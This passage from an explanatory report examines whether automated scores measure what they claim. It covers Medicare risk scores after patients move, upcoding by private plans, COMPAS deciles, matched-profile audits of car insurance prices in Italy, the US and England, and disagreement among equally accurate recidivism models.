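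measured health = hᵢₜ + γⱼ + τₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here hᵢₜ is the true health of person i in year t, γⱼ is the effect of recording habits in region j, τₜ is a change that affects everyone in that year, and εᵢⱼₜ is chance. For someone who never moves, h and γ always appear together, so no amount of data can separate them. When someone moves, γ changes immediately, but their health should stay about the same.

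Suppose the average score is 0.95 in one region and 1.15 in another, and people's scores rise by 0.10 as soon as they move from the lower-scoring region to the higher-scoring one. That rise is half of the 0.20 gap between the regions, so half of the gap comes from the place. The other half comes from differences between the residents, which stay with them when they move.

This sum assumes that moving has no effect of its own. If every move adds 0.03 to a person's score, perhaps because of a new doctor's thorough first appointment, people going to the higher region will gain 0.13 and people going the other way will lose only 0.07. The evaluator can remove the common part by taking half the difference between the two changes:

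(0.13 − (−0.07)) / 2 = 0.10

Finkelstein and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 2.5 million Medicare patients, of whom about half a million moved between 1998 and 2008. They used the logarithm of the score, so that a place raises or lowers everyone's score by the same percentage. The gap between regions with above-average and below-average scores was 0.115 on this scale, or about 12%. They attributed 51.5% of the gap (0.059) to place and the rest (0.056) to patients. For three other measures of health that rely on recorded diagnoses, the share due to place was 57 to 58%.

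Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017), in *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, used these results to calculate a correction for each of the 306 regions. This time they looked only at a short period around each move, and again found that diagnostic practice accounted for half of the regional variation in measured health. The corrections ranged from a 13% reduction for Miami to a 10% increase for St Paul, Minnesota.

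They also corrected the scores for McAllen and El Paso, two places in Texas that became well known in 2009, when Atul Gawande asked in the New Yorker why care in McAllen cost so much. Patients in McAllen looked 25% sicker than patients in El Paso before the correction and 15% sicker after it. Both sides of the argument over McAllen were therefore partly right, because its doctors diagnosed more intensively and its residents were in worse health. More widely, regions with sicker residents also tended to have doctors who diagnosed more intensively, so the uncorrected scores exaggerated real differences in health.

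The method estimates differences between regions, so it cannot show which region records illness correctly. Doctors in Miami may code conditions that hardly matter, or doctors in St Paul may leave out conditions that do. The corrections also apply to regional averages, so a patient in Miami whose doctor rarely enters a diagnosis would get the same 13% reduction as one whose doctor enters everything.

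The effect on payments to private plans is harder to work out than the effect on scores. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that payments would rise or fall by as much as 10 to 15% in some regions if Medicare used their corrected scores. But the base amount also varies by county, and Medicare has historically set it near the local cost of covering someone of average health. If a county's scores make its residents look sicker than they are, Medicare would probably underestimate that cost, and the lower base amount would offset some of the overpayment.

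### Moves prompted by illness, and places that change health

One objection to this test is that people move because they are ill. In a national survey of older Americans, 13% of the reasons movers gave concerned health problems or health services. The most common reason, at 31%, was to be near or with their children.

Moves prompted by illness distort the estimate only if they go mainly in one direction. If people who fall ill are equally likely to move to either region, their illness raises scores after both kinds of move and cancels out. But suppose sick people tend to move to the region with the higher scores, perhaps for its hospitals, and this adds another 0.04 to the average change in that direction. The average score of people moving there now rises by 0.17, the estimate is (0.17 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.12, and the evaluator wrongly attributes 60% of the gap to place instead of half.

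Finkelstein and colleagues looked for signs of this in the timing. If health had declined slowly before the move, the number of recorded chronic conditions would have risen in the years leading up to it, but they found no meaningful rise. After the move, the number jumped by about half the gap between the two regions and then stayed nearly level for years, whereas a sudden illness would probably have produced a spike that faded as the patient recovered. In the same survey, people who rated their health lower than before were no more likely to move.

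A place can also change people's health, through its air, its food or the quality of its doctors. Most such effects should build up slowly, so they would not produce a jump in the first year followed by little further change. Even stronger evidence against this explanation comes from people who moved to regions where doctors record less. Their measured health improved by about as much as it worsened for people moving the opposite way, yet conditions such as heart failure and chronic lung disease do not usually go away after a move.

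This symmetry also supports the conclusion of Finkelstein and colleagues that the regions seem to differ mostly in how often doctors put a known condition on a claim. If doctors in high-scoring regions mainly discovered diseases that doctors elsewhere miss, patients would keep the new diagnoses when they left, and scores would rise after moves to those regions by more than they fell after moves away.

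A person's address can change in a database without the person moving. Some people in the Medicare records had apparently only redirected their Social Security payments, for instance to a child who managed their money, and others divided the year between two homes. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore counted people as movers only if the share of their care received in the new region rose by at least 75 percentage points. This rule excluded 35% of those whose address had changed exactly once. An evaluator who skipped this step would include many people whose doctors had not changed, and would probably underestimate the effect of place.

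### Changing insurer instead of region

A person can also change who handles their records without moving home. Americans on Medicare, for example, can choose between the traditional programme and a private plan. Most payments in traditional Medicare do not depend on the diagnoses a doctor records, but a private plan is paid more for each extra condition that adds to the risk score. If the score measures the person's health, it should not depend on which insurer they choose.

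Geruso and Layton looked at the average score of everyone in a county, whichever insurance they had. Sicker or healthier people may prefer private plans, so comparing members' scores directly could confuse differences in health with differences in how illness is recorded. For example, a county might have 1,000 people on Medicare with an average score of 1.00, and 100 of them might switch to private plans. If the plans record illness just as traditional Medicare does, the county's average stays at 1.00 no matter who switches. If it rises to 1.0064, the total has gone up by 6.4 points, or 0.064 for each person who switched.

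Enrolment in private Medicare plans grew quickly after 2006, by different amounts in different counties. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a county's private enrolment, its average risk score rose by 0.64 points. Private plans therefore gave people scores 6.4% higher in their first year than traditional Medicare would have given them, and 8.7% higher by the second. Real illness could hardly have changed so fast, since 39% of a county's Medicare population would have had to develop diabetes to raise its average score by 6.4%.

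Geruso and Layton checked the result by following individuals in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and joined Medicare. Before then, those who later chose private plans and those who later chose traditional Medicare had similar commercial insurance. The difference between the two groups' scores was stable until they joined Medicare, then jumped.

The effect was larger where insurers had more influence over doctors. In plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups, scores were 16% higher than in traditional Medicare, nearly three times the effect in other plans. Geruso and Layton estimated that the higher scores would cost the government about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per private-plan member, if Medicare made no correction.

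People in the industry call this upcoding, a word that covers both honest and dishonest behaviour. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) quotes a RAND definition in which upcoding means recording a patient as more complex than one would if payment did not depend on it. Recording a disease that the patient never had is fraud, but recording a real one that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to code is legal and may even be good practice. This difference matters less for construct validity than it does legally, since in both cases two people in equal health get different scores because of who insures them.

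### Medicare's corrections

Medicare began to reduce private plans' scores in 2010 to allow for this. It took off 3.41% at first, then 4.91% from 2014 and 5.91% in 2018. Geruso and Layton object that the reduction is too small and does not account for the large differences between types of plan. Multiplying their estimates by 0.9409, the share left after a 5.91% cut, shows the effect of a uniform reduction.

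| How far a plan's recording raises scores | Score after the 5.91% cut, relative to traditional Medicare |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.9% too low |
| 6.4% (average in the first year) | 0.1% too high |
| 8.7% (average by the second year) | 2.3% too high |
| 16% (provider-owned plans) | 9.1% too high |

A plan that records illness the way traditional Medicare does would lose money under this rule, while a provider-owned plan would keep more than half of its advantage. The uniform cut makes the average more accurate but leaves plans with the same reason to look for more diagnoses.

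*The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding intensity in Medicare* (2024) traces many of the extra diagnoses to health risk assessments, which are check-ups that list a member's conditions, and chart reviews, in which staff search old medical notes for conditions missing from the bills. It compares matched groups of people using diagnoses from 2018. Without the diagnoses from these two sources, members of private plans looked about as sick as people in traditional Medicare whose doctors belonged to accountable care organisations, groups of providers that share responsibility for a patient's costs. Including them raised private-plan scores by 9.8%. The assessments alone added 3.6% in private plans, 1.2% in accountable care organisations and 0.9% in the rest of traditional Medicare, so the increase was largest where the financial incentive was strongest.

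Medicare adopted a new version of the score for 2024 that changes some of the conditions that count towards it. The same research concludes that this could reduce the problem, but that the changes do not cover all the groups of conditions that assessments and chart reviews inflate. Using inputs that depend less on a doctor's habits would be a more thorough remedy. Song and colleagues suggest the stage of a cancer or, for heart failure, how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.

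### What a move would show about a reoffending score

None of the COMPAS research described so far tracks how the same person's score changes after a move. Jabri, for example, compared different men who lived in different parts of Broward County, so her estimates could mix the effect of a neighbourhood with differences between the men. Following the same people would help, but the results would be harder to interpret than the Medicare results, because a move can quickly change someone's real risk of reoffending.

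The best-known evidence comes from New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of the housing in 2005 and many people leaving prison afterwards could not return to their old neighbourhoods. The sociologist David Kirk used this as a natural experiment, since the storm determined who could return more than anyone's character or plans did. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*, which reviews this research, reports Kirk's finding that former prisoners who moved away from their old parish (the Louisiana term for a county) were 15 percentage points less likely to go back to prison.

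That is a large effect, but going back to prison is partly an official decision. A man who settles in a new parish may get a different parole officer, different police and a different court. Some of the 15-point difference could arise because these officials watch him less closely or overlook more. The same doubt applies to a British study in the review, which found that young offenders who left London were less likely to be convicted again than those who stayed.

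A Chicago study by Sharkey and Sampson in the same review is more informative on this point because it used survey data, which should depend less on the police than conviction records do. Teenagers who moved out of the city became less violent, but those who moved to another neighbourhood inside it became more violent, so moving does not in itself reduce violence. *Neighborhood effects and consequences of criminal justice contact* describes a similar pattern among people with criminal records: moving to a poorer area makes reoffending more likely, and moving to a better one makes it less likely. It adds that people with records often end up in poorer areas. But people who move to a better area may also have more money or family support, which could explain part of the difference.

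If place affects reoffending, a score that changes soon after a move might be correct. Medicare's evaluators could rule out real change because chronic diseases don't come and go within months, but a man who no longer sees his old friends every day may become less likely to offend within weeks. To test whether his risk had changed, an evaluator would need a measure of offending that local police do not control, such as confidential surveys or, for violence, hospital records of injuries.

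A score that stays the same after a move is not necessarily sound either. Medicare's score uses one year of diagnoses, so the old region's diagnostic habits soon stop affecting it, but a criminal record lasts much longer. In the earlier example, police detect 10% of offences in area A and 20% in area B. Over ten years, someone who commits 5 offences a year in B will average 10 arrests, and so will someone who commits 10 a year in A. If the person from B then moves to A, a model that relies on past arrests will give them both the same score, although one offended half as often as the other. The mover's score has not changed, but it still reflects the policing in B.

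An evaluator could detect this by comparing newcomers with long-term residents who have the same score. Once both men live in A, under the same police, the newcomer averages 0.5 arrests a year and the resident averages 1. The move itself might have reduced the newcomer's offending, so the evaluator should also compare people who move from A to B with residents of B who have the same score. If moving reduces offending, these newcomers will also have fewer arrests than the residents. If the difference comes from policing in the old area, they will have more, because ten arrests in A represent twice as many offences as ten arrests in B.

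The evidence on moving also affects what a court should do with a high score. If a different address can lower a person's chance of returning to prison by around 15 percentage points, part of the risk comes from their circumstances, and help with housing might reduce it. A judge who reads the score as a measure of how dangerous the person is would have no reason to consider such help.

### Local comparison groups in COMPAS

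A COMPAS decile can also change after a move for a reason unrelated to offending or policing, because each agency chooses its own comparison group. Suppose a man's raw score is higher than 65% of the scores in one county's comparison group, which gives him a decile of 7, or medium risk. He then moves to a county whose comparison group has lower raw scores. His answers and record are the same, so his raw score is unchanged, but it is now higher than 82% of the group's scores. His decile becomes 9, or high risk.

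The effect of the comparison group is much easier to test than a difference in recording, because nobody has to move. An analyst can take a set of raw scores, convert them with each agency's comparison group, and count how many people change category. Medicare's score does not have this problem, because everyone's score is relative to the same national average.

Local ranks have a legitimate use. A probation office with 50 places on a treatment course needs to know which of its own clients have the highest risk, and a national ranking might put nearly all of them in the same category. But a judge who sees "high risk" on a report is likely to take it as a description of the defendant, not of how he compares with others in the county. Agencies could avoid much of this confusion by printing the decile alongside the raw score, the name of the comparison group and the rearrest rate for people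 with similar raw scores.

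## Testing insurance prices by changing only the address

An evaluator can test how a car insurer treats an address by requesting quotes for the same driver at two addresses. This takes only minutes because insurers quote a price for whatever details someone types into a form, whereas the Medicare researchers waited for people to move. How to interpret the price difference depends on which of two claims the insurer makes.

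The score behind an insurance price can be interpreted as a forecast of claim costs, meaning what the insurer will pay out on the policy over the next year. It can also be interpreted as a measure of how carefully the customer drives or, for home insurance, how carefully they live. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city centre and drives exactly as before. The traffic is heavier there, thieves take more cars and garages charge more for repairs, so she will probably cost the insurer more. A higher price is consistent with the score as a forecast of costs. But because her driving hasn't changed, a score that rises with her new postcode is wrong as a measure of how carefully she drives.

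Insurers also add expenses and profit to the expected claims, and some then adjust the price for how customers are likely to respond. Fei Huang, an actuarial researcher quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, found that this adjustment moves prices further from risk. A price gap between two postcodes may therefore come from the risk estimate or from what the insurer thinks it can charge there.

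### How a matched-profile audit works

A matched-profile audit submits profiles that are identical except for one detail and compares the results. For an address, the evaluator would:

1. Write a complete profile, with an answer to every question on the form, such as age, car, mileage and claims history.
2. Make copies that differ only in the address.
3. Request the quotes close together in time and in random order, so that a general price change during the study doesn't affect one address more than another.
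4. Submit some profiles twice without changing anything. The differences between these identical requests show how much prices vary for other reasons, such as a website trying out different prices on different visitors.
5. Subtract one price from the other within each pair, and check whether the gaps are larger than those between identical requests.

Repeating the test with several driver profiles is useful because an insurer may add a lot for a postcode when the driver is 20 and very little when the driver is 50. The audit is strong evidence that the address affects the price, since nothing else differs. To judge whether the effect is justified, the evaluator also needs claims records.

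### Car insurance in Italy

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, used this method on a popular comparison website in July 2020. They combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three home cities, two cars, two mileages and six claims histories. After removing 18-year-olds with powerful cars, which Italian law forbids them to drive, they had 2,160 profiles and obtained 19,608 quotes from nine insurers.

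The researchers focused mainly on gender and birthplace because insurers are not supposed to use them. A European court ruled out gender as a pricing factor in 2011, and in 2014 the Italian regulator asked insurers to disregard country of birth. For each set of other details, they requested quotes for all 12 combinations of gender and birthplace in random order, usually in one session.

The quotes still depended on birthplace. The average of the five cheapest quotes was typically €84 higher for a driver born in Ghana than for the same driver born in Milan, and €53 higher for one born in Naples. Identical requests gave averages within €5 of each other 89% of the time, but fewer than 10% of pairs were that close when only the birthplace differed. Changing the gender also changed many quotes, but neither men nor women were consistently quoted more.

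The typical surcharge for drivers born in Laos was €78. Only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so no insurer could have had enough claims from people born there to estimate their risk. On one insurer's website, the median surcharges for Ghana and Laos were both €213, which suggests that the insurer had put the two countries in one category. An insurer had told an earlier official inquiry that birthplace was a proxy for where people learned to drive. That can't explain the €213, because the website required the driver's date of arrival in Italy, and the date entered was two years before the date of the driving licence.

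The driver's home city affected prices more than birthplace did, and it also affected which insurers offered a quote. One insurer always appeared for residents of Milan and Rome but for only 26% of the Naples profiles, although Italian law requires insurers to offer compulsory cover to everyone. Comparing only the displayed prices would have missed this.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 requests. The table gives the median price difference for each change.

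| Detail changed | Cheapest quote | Average of the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €29 | €113 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | €103 | €128 |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | €125 | €252 |
| Living in Naples instead of Milan | €147 | €278 |
| Nothing (identical requests) | €0 | €0 |

The effect of living in Naples varied widely. A Naples address raised the cheapest quote by €1,752 or more for one pair in 20, and lowered it by €255 or more for another one in 20.

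Rondina and colleagues doubt that the risk is higher in Naples, because official statistics for 2022 show more road accidents and a higher road death rate per resident in Milan. This is fairly weak evidence, since neither figure measures accidents per insured car or their cost. The compulsory cover pays only for harm to other people, so car theft can't explain the price gap, but expensive repairs or injury claims could.

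### Comparing a price gap with a claims gap

Suppose an insurer quotes the same driver £400 a year in Westgate and £480 in Eastgate. Claims records show average payouts of £250 for each insured car in Westgate and £280 in Eastgate, for the same level of cover. The price gap is £80 and the claims gap is £30, but some of the remaining £50 may be legitimate, because the price has to cover other costs too. Suppose each policy costs £70 to run, and 20% of the price goes on commission and profit:

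price = (average claims + 70) / 0.8

This gives £400 for Westgate, as quoted, and £437.50 for Eastgate. Claims therefore justify £37.50 of the gap, and £42.50 is unexplained.

The evaluator should then check whether chance could explain the rest. A price of £480 would be justified only if claims in Eastgate averaged £314 per car each year. If Eastgate has 1,000 insured cars and about 100 claims a year, averaging £2,800 each, the average payout is about £280 per car. The number of claims will typically vary by about 10 from year to year, which alone moves that average by £28, so a true average of £314 is quite possible. With nine years of records, the uncertainty falls to about £9, and £314 becomes implausible unless the area has changed.

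### ZIP codes in the United States

Insurers rarely publish claims by area. For a 2017 study, ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports asked every state's insurance commissioner for payouts by ZIP code and got figures from four: California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. In one of ProPublica's examples, a customer in a mostly minority Illinois ZIP code paid 51% more for one part of his cover than a customer in a largely white ZIP code, although insurers paid out 20% less on claims for that part in the first customer's ZIP code.

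Two customers' prices can differ for many reasons, so the main analysis in ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* used a single profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The reporters compared her quotes in minority and other ZIP codes with similar average payouts, concentrating on the riskier areas. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged her over 10% more in minority ZIP codes, as did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. The results were similar for 43 other profiles.

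James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected that payouts averaged over all insurers are a poor guide to any one insurer's risk. Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) printed the two organizations' reply in full. ProPublica had also found one insurer's own figures to check against, in a California filing by Nationwide. Nationwide's losses were only moderately correlated with the state's (0.43), but using them widened the gap for its subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. This answers Lynch's objection well, though only for one company in one state.

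Another weakness is that payouts depend on how much cover people buy. If drivers in minority ZIP codes choose policies with lower limits, payouts there will look low for the number of crashes, and a quote for a fixed amount of cover will look too expensive. California caps the payouts in its figures to remove this effect, but the other three states' figures were uncapped. California had fewer large gaps, which fits this explanation, but it also has stricter rules.

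California insurers must give location less weight than driving record. They also need claims from at least 6,000 accidents in a ZIP code to rely only on their own data there. Otherwise they must also use the state's data, and if that is still insufficient, they may group neighbouring ZIP codes. ProPublica found that the companies with the largest gaps used this grouping. Grouping can give a costly ZIP code with few customers the lower average of its neighbours, so part of California's gap may come from undercharging some white areas.

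In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) reanalysed the Illinois quotes. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white ($482 against $356), while average claim costs were 11.6% higher ($179 against $161). After adjusting for claim costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year.

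Huang and Hooker counted every insurer as failing because they allowed a gap of only $18.51, or 5% of the average premium. But USAA Casualty and Garrison, whose gaps were about 9%, would have passed a looser limit of 25% that the researchers also applied.

The paper's main contribution is statistical. The usual formula for standard errors assumes random noise, but an insurer's formula gives the same profile the same price every time, so the usual standard errors can be badly wrong. This error made little difference to the test of price gaps, because the gaps were so large, but it greatly affected a test of whether claim costs partly stand in for race. That test measures how strongly prices follow claim costs, then checks how much that relationship changes after accounting for each ZIP code's racial make-up. The usual formula found no significant change at any insurer, while the corrected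 one found a significant change at all 34 and a change of more than 10% at 16.

Huang told UNSW BusinessThink that these results are meant to illustrate the method, not to judge any individual insurer. The claims data were from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes from 2017, and approved pricing factors that the researchers couldn't see may explain some of the gap. Earlier US research is mixed. Fabris and colleagues describe a 1998 Missouri study that found no sign of higher insurance profits in minority ZIP codes, and a 2007 study of 836 quotes that found higher prices in areas that were poorer and had a larger share of Black residents, even after adjusting for risk.

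### Postcodes in England

Citizens Advice, a British charity, commissioned a smaller audit in the summer of 2021. According to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, researchers requested 649 quotes for six invented customers across eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half the residents were from ethnic minorities. Changing the customer's name made no significant difference, so the address seems to have mattered rather than the applicant's apparent ethnicity. The charity reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the gap.

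The main problem is that the test covered only eight areas. Requesting more quotes makes the price in each postcode more certain, but it doesn't help to separate ethnicity from everything else that differs among the areas. The charity also had no data on claims costs by postcode and had to rely on general local statistics.

The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity, and that two people with the same details in the same postcode pay the same. LBC, under the same headline, also quoted it as saying that "insurance is priced on individual risk levels." The initial reply answers a charge of direct discrimination, but the claim about individual risk goes too far if the price depends on postcode. A postcode's claims record mostly describes other people. It can be a good reason to expect higher costs, but it doesn't show how any one resident drives.

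A year later, Citizens Advice analysed what its clients had paid and estimated that people of colour paid £250 more than white people. The analysis used real bills but adjusted only for other demographic factors, so differences in cars or claims histories could explain part of the result. BBC Verify has since run another test that changed only the postcode. In Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, the insurer Direct Line gives much the same answer as the trade association. Insurers could settle the matter more convincingly by publishing their claim costs for the postcodes in dispute.

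### Credit history

Many American insurers also use a credit-based insurance score, which they calculate from a customer's credit history, including whether the customer pays bills on time. Insurers began using these scores in the mid-1990s, and by 2007 all the major US car insurers used them in some way. The woman in ProPublica's study had excellent credit in every ZIP code, so her own credit history can't explain the gaps in her quotes.

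*Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress, found that these scores are effective predictors of customers' claims. They predict both the number of claims and the total cost, according to *The FTC Releases its Credit-Based Insurance Scores Report* (Wright, 2007), a summary of the findings. Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, so using the scores probably made them pay more.

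Consumer groups objected to the data. In the Honolulu Advertiser, they compared the study to smoking research that used data chosen by tobacco companies. They also complained that the FTC had found no explanation for the link between credit and claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that without an explanation, insurers could price by any characteristic, even hair colour.

This second objection matters only if an insurer says the score measures careful driving. The insurer then has to rule out other explanations, as Cronbach and Meehl argued about psychological tests, and several are plausible.

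| Possible reason for the link | What claims and driving records would show |
|---|---|
| People who are careful with money are careful on the road | Low scorers cause more crashes per mile, including crashes where the other driver makes the claim |
| People who are short of money claim for damage that others would pay for themselves | Low scorers make more small claims for their own cars, but other drivers don't claim against them more often |
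| People with low scores live in areas with costlier claims | The link weakens among people in the same ZIP code |
| People with low scores drive more, or at more dangerous times | The link weakens among people with similar recorded mileage and hours |

Only the first supports reading the score as a measure of care. Even then, a driver who misses two payments after losing a job would get a lower score without driving any differently. Consumers Union similarly objected in Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007) that customers with spotless driving records could pay more because of their credit.

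California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow car insurers to use credit history. Such a ban can be reasonable even if credit-based scores predict claims well. But Wright notes that more accurate scores may make insurers more willing to cover high-risk drivers, and without the scores, customers who are cheap to insure would pay more of the cost of insuring those who are not.

### Driving data from phones and cars

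Some insurers offer to record how a customer drives, using a phone app or a device in the car. The data can include speed, hard braking, mileage and time of day. These reflect how carefully someone drives much more directly than a postcode or credit history does. Recording can also make existing inputs more useful. Fabris and colleagues found that annual mileage barely affected Italian prices, although other research treats it as a strong predictor of claims. They suspect that insurers gave it little weight because they can't check the mileage customers report. A tracking device would solve this by recording it.

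Location can still affect such a score. Suppose a careful driver brakes hard 6 times per 100 miles in city traffic but would do so only twice on country roads, while a careless country driver does so 5 times. Ranking them by hard braking would rate the careful driver as worse. Comparing each driver with others on the same kind of road would correct this, as long as city and country drivers are equally careful on average. The uncorrected count may still forecast costs better, because city traffic leads to more crashes. As with postcodes, the right version depends on whether the score is claimed to measure careful driving or to forecast costs.

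Other inputs have similar problems. Driving at 3 a.m. is more dangerous, but a nurse on night shifts has little choice about it. A phone may also record trips that its owner took as a passenger. An evaluator can ask the same people to drive set routes in different areas and compare their scores, since a driving style can't be typed into a form. The evaluator can also check whether the score predicts crashes the driver caused, and not only the total cost of claims.

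### Rules for insurers' algorithms in 2026

Colorado has gone further than most US states in regulating these inputs. In 2021 it passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurance, and in 2023 it introduced detailed rules for life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended those rules to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. The rules cover external consumer data and any model that uses it. For car insurers, this data includes credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and driving data.

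Insurers must have a system, overseen by the board, for finding out whether the data or models lead to unfair discrimination by race. They must list every model with its stated purpose, monitor its performance and take responsibility for tools they buy from other companies. They must also ensure that the data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate for its intended purpose," which comes close to requiring construct validity. Car insurers had to file their first full compliance report by 1 July 2026.

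Testing is the weak point of the regulation, which requires insurers to describe the statistical tests they run to detect discrimination, although Colorado has not yet said what those tests should be. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state reissued its guidance on 10 June 2026, confirming that insurers can omit the description until the state adopts a standard. Colorado published a draft test for life insurers in September 2023. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that the industry found the draft too prescriptive and proposed its own version in June 2024. Such tests often require inferring customers' race, and Huang and Hooker warn that errors in that inference can bias the measured gap.

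Other states are considering new rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that Connecticut's proposal would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems. In September, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). A regulator could check compliance by changing only the marital status on a quote form. When Rondina and colleagues did this in Italy, changing a driver from married to widowed raised the average of the five cheapest quotes by a median of €35.

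## Testing whether the score survives new data and new versions of the model

In the Italian insurance audits, two identical requests usually returned the same price or one close to it. Most automated scores should pass that test, because a formula given the same inputs produces the same result. Scores are less likely to stay the same after changes such as analysts retraining a model or agencies losing access to each other's records. These changes can move a person across a cut-off even if that person has done nothing.

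An evaluator can test for this by scoring the same people again and changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | How to run the test | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the same model twice, or have two members of staff fill in the same form | The software or the staff are inconsistent |
| The source of the records | Score the same people from another agency's files | The score depends on who keeps the records |
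| The model | Retrain it on another sample from the same years, or use a different method that predicts equally well | The score depends on chance or on the analysts' choices |
| The year | Score the same people with a model trained on later data | The people, the recording, or the link between inputs and outcome has changed |

Each comparison should report the rank correlation and the share of people who cross the cut-off. The rank correlation is 1 if both versions put everyone in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. An evaluator needs both figures because many people near the cut-off may cross it even when most people barely move in the ranking.

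### Two equally accurate models

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people and has the staff to investigate 500. Its analysts build two models that each flag 500 people, of whom 100 go on to have the predicted event, so the models are equally accurate. But only 350 people are on both lists. Each list has 150 people who are not on the other, so the choice of model decides whether the agency investigates each of these 300 people.

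The agency could accurately report that its two models agree on 97% of people, largely because neither flags 9,350 of them. That figure means little when a score flags so few people. Two lists of 500 names drawn at random would share only about 25 names, yet they would agree on about 90.5% of people. The agency would be more informative if it reported that 30% of the people on either list would not be on the other.

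The outcomes may help the agency decide what to do about those 300. If 80 of the 350 people flagged by both models have the event, the rate in that group is 23%. Each model's other 20 cases are then among the 150 people it alone flagged, a rate of 13%. The agency would have good reason to start with the people on both lists.

### Seventy-eight models in Catalonia

Real models can disagree less than they would in the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained new models to predict whether people would return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. They kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

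Two models picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models. The 91% is much stronger evidence of agreement than the 97% in the earlier example, because each model flagged about 40% of people, and unrelated models flagging that many would have agreed only slightly more than half the time. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

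The models agreed this well even though they gave quite different weights to the same inputs. Singh and Castillo suggest that their design rules helped by requiring every adverse factor to raise the score or leave it unchanged. Earlier research on other datasets, including COMPAS data, often found substantial disagreement.

When the models disagree about a person, the researchers propose using the lowest score, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This rule flagged 27.8% of people who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0% for their basic model, but it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0%. Some of the reduction in false positives probably came from correcting for a known fault in the training data, which for releases between 2015 and 2018 included only people who had already gone back to prison. This fault would make the models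 overestimate risk. Raising the basic model's cut-off might have had a similar effect.

All 78 models were also trained on the same prison records, so their agreement is evidence of reliability rather than validity. The same is true of agreement between two scores trained on arrests.

### Choices that analysts make before training

*Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) uses the term predictive inconsistency for cases where reasonable technical choices give the same person different scores. Many of these choices come before anyone trains a model. Designers can define reoffending as an arrest, a conviction or a prison sentence, and follow people for two, three or five years. They also decide how to fill gaps in the data and where "high risk" begins. For one violence score, extending the follow-up from 3.5 to 10 years raised the share of people counted as violent reoffenders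 from 15% to 43%.

In *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case, one tool classed Gordon as high risk for another sexual offence and a second tool classed him as average risk. The labels may explain some of the difference, because one tool had three categories and the other had five. But a judge who saw only one of the reports would not have known that the tools disagreed.

Greene and colleagues propose using multiverse analysis to find out how often such conflicts occur, which they did not measure themselves. A group that includes legal experts and people likely to be scored would agree on which choices are reasonable. Analysts would then build a model for each combination of choices and report each person's range of scores. The agency could decline to score anyone whose range is too wide. The range would be a minimum, because analysts can vary their own choices but not how police recorded an arrest.

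*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) describes an unnamed English police force that multiplies a person's estimated risk of reoffending by the total harm of their past offences. A murder counts for 100 and a burglary for 40. Someone with a risk value of 0.5 and two burglaries therefore scores 40, while someone with a risk value of 0.3 and one murder scores 30. If the force cut the weight for burglary to 25, the first person's score would fall to 25 and the order would reverse, even though neither person's likelihood of reoffending had changed. An evaluator should therefore test the risk estimate separately from the harm weights, which reflect value judgments more than predictions.

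### Bristol's child-exploitation scores

In Bristol, the score changed because its underlying data changed. In 2015, Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police formed a joint team called Insight Bristol. It combined about 35 sets of records, including police intelligence, school attendance, housing and mental health, into the Think Family Database, which holds information on nearly half a million people. In June 2026, Liberty Investigates and WIRED published an investigation of the project by the reporters Wilding and Burgess, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. It drew on hundreds of pages of documents from public records requests.

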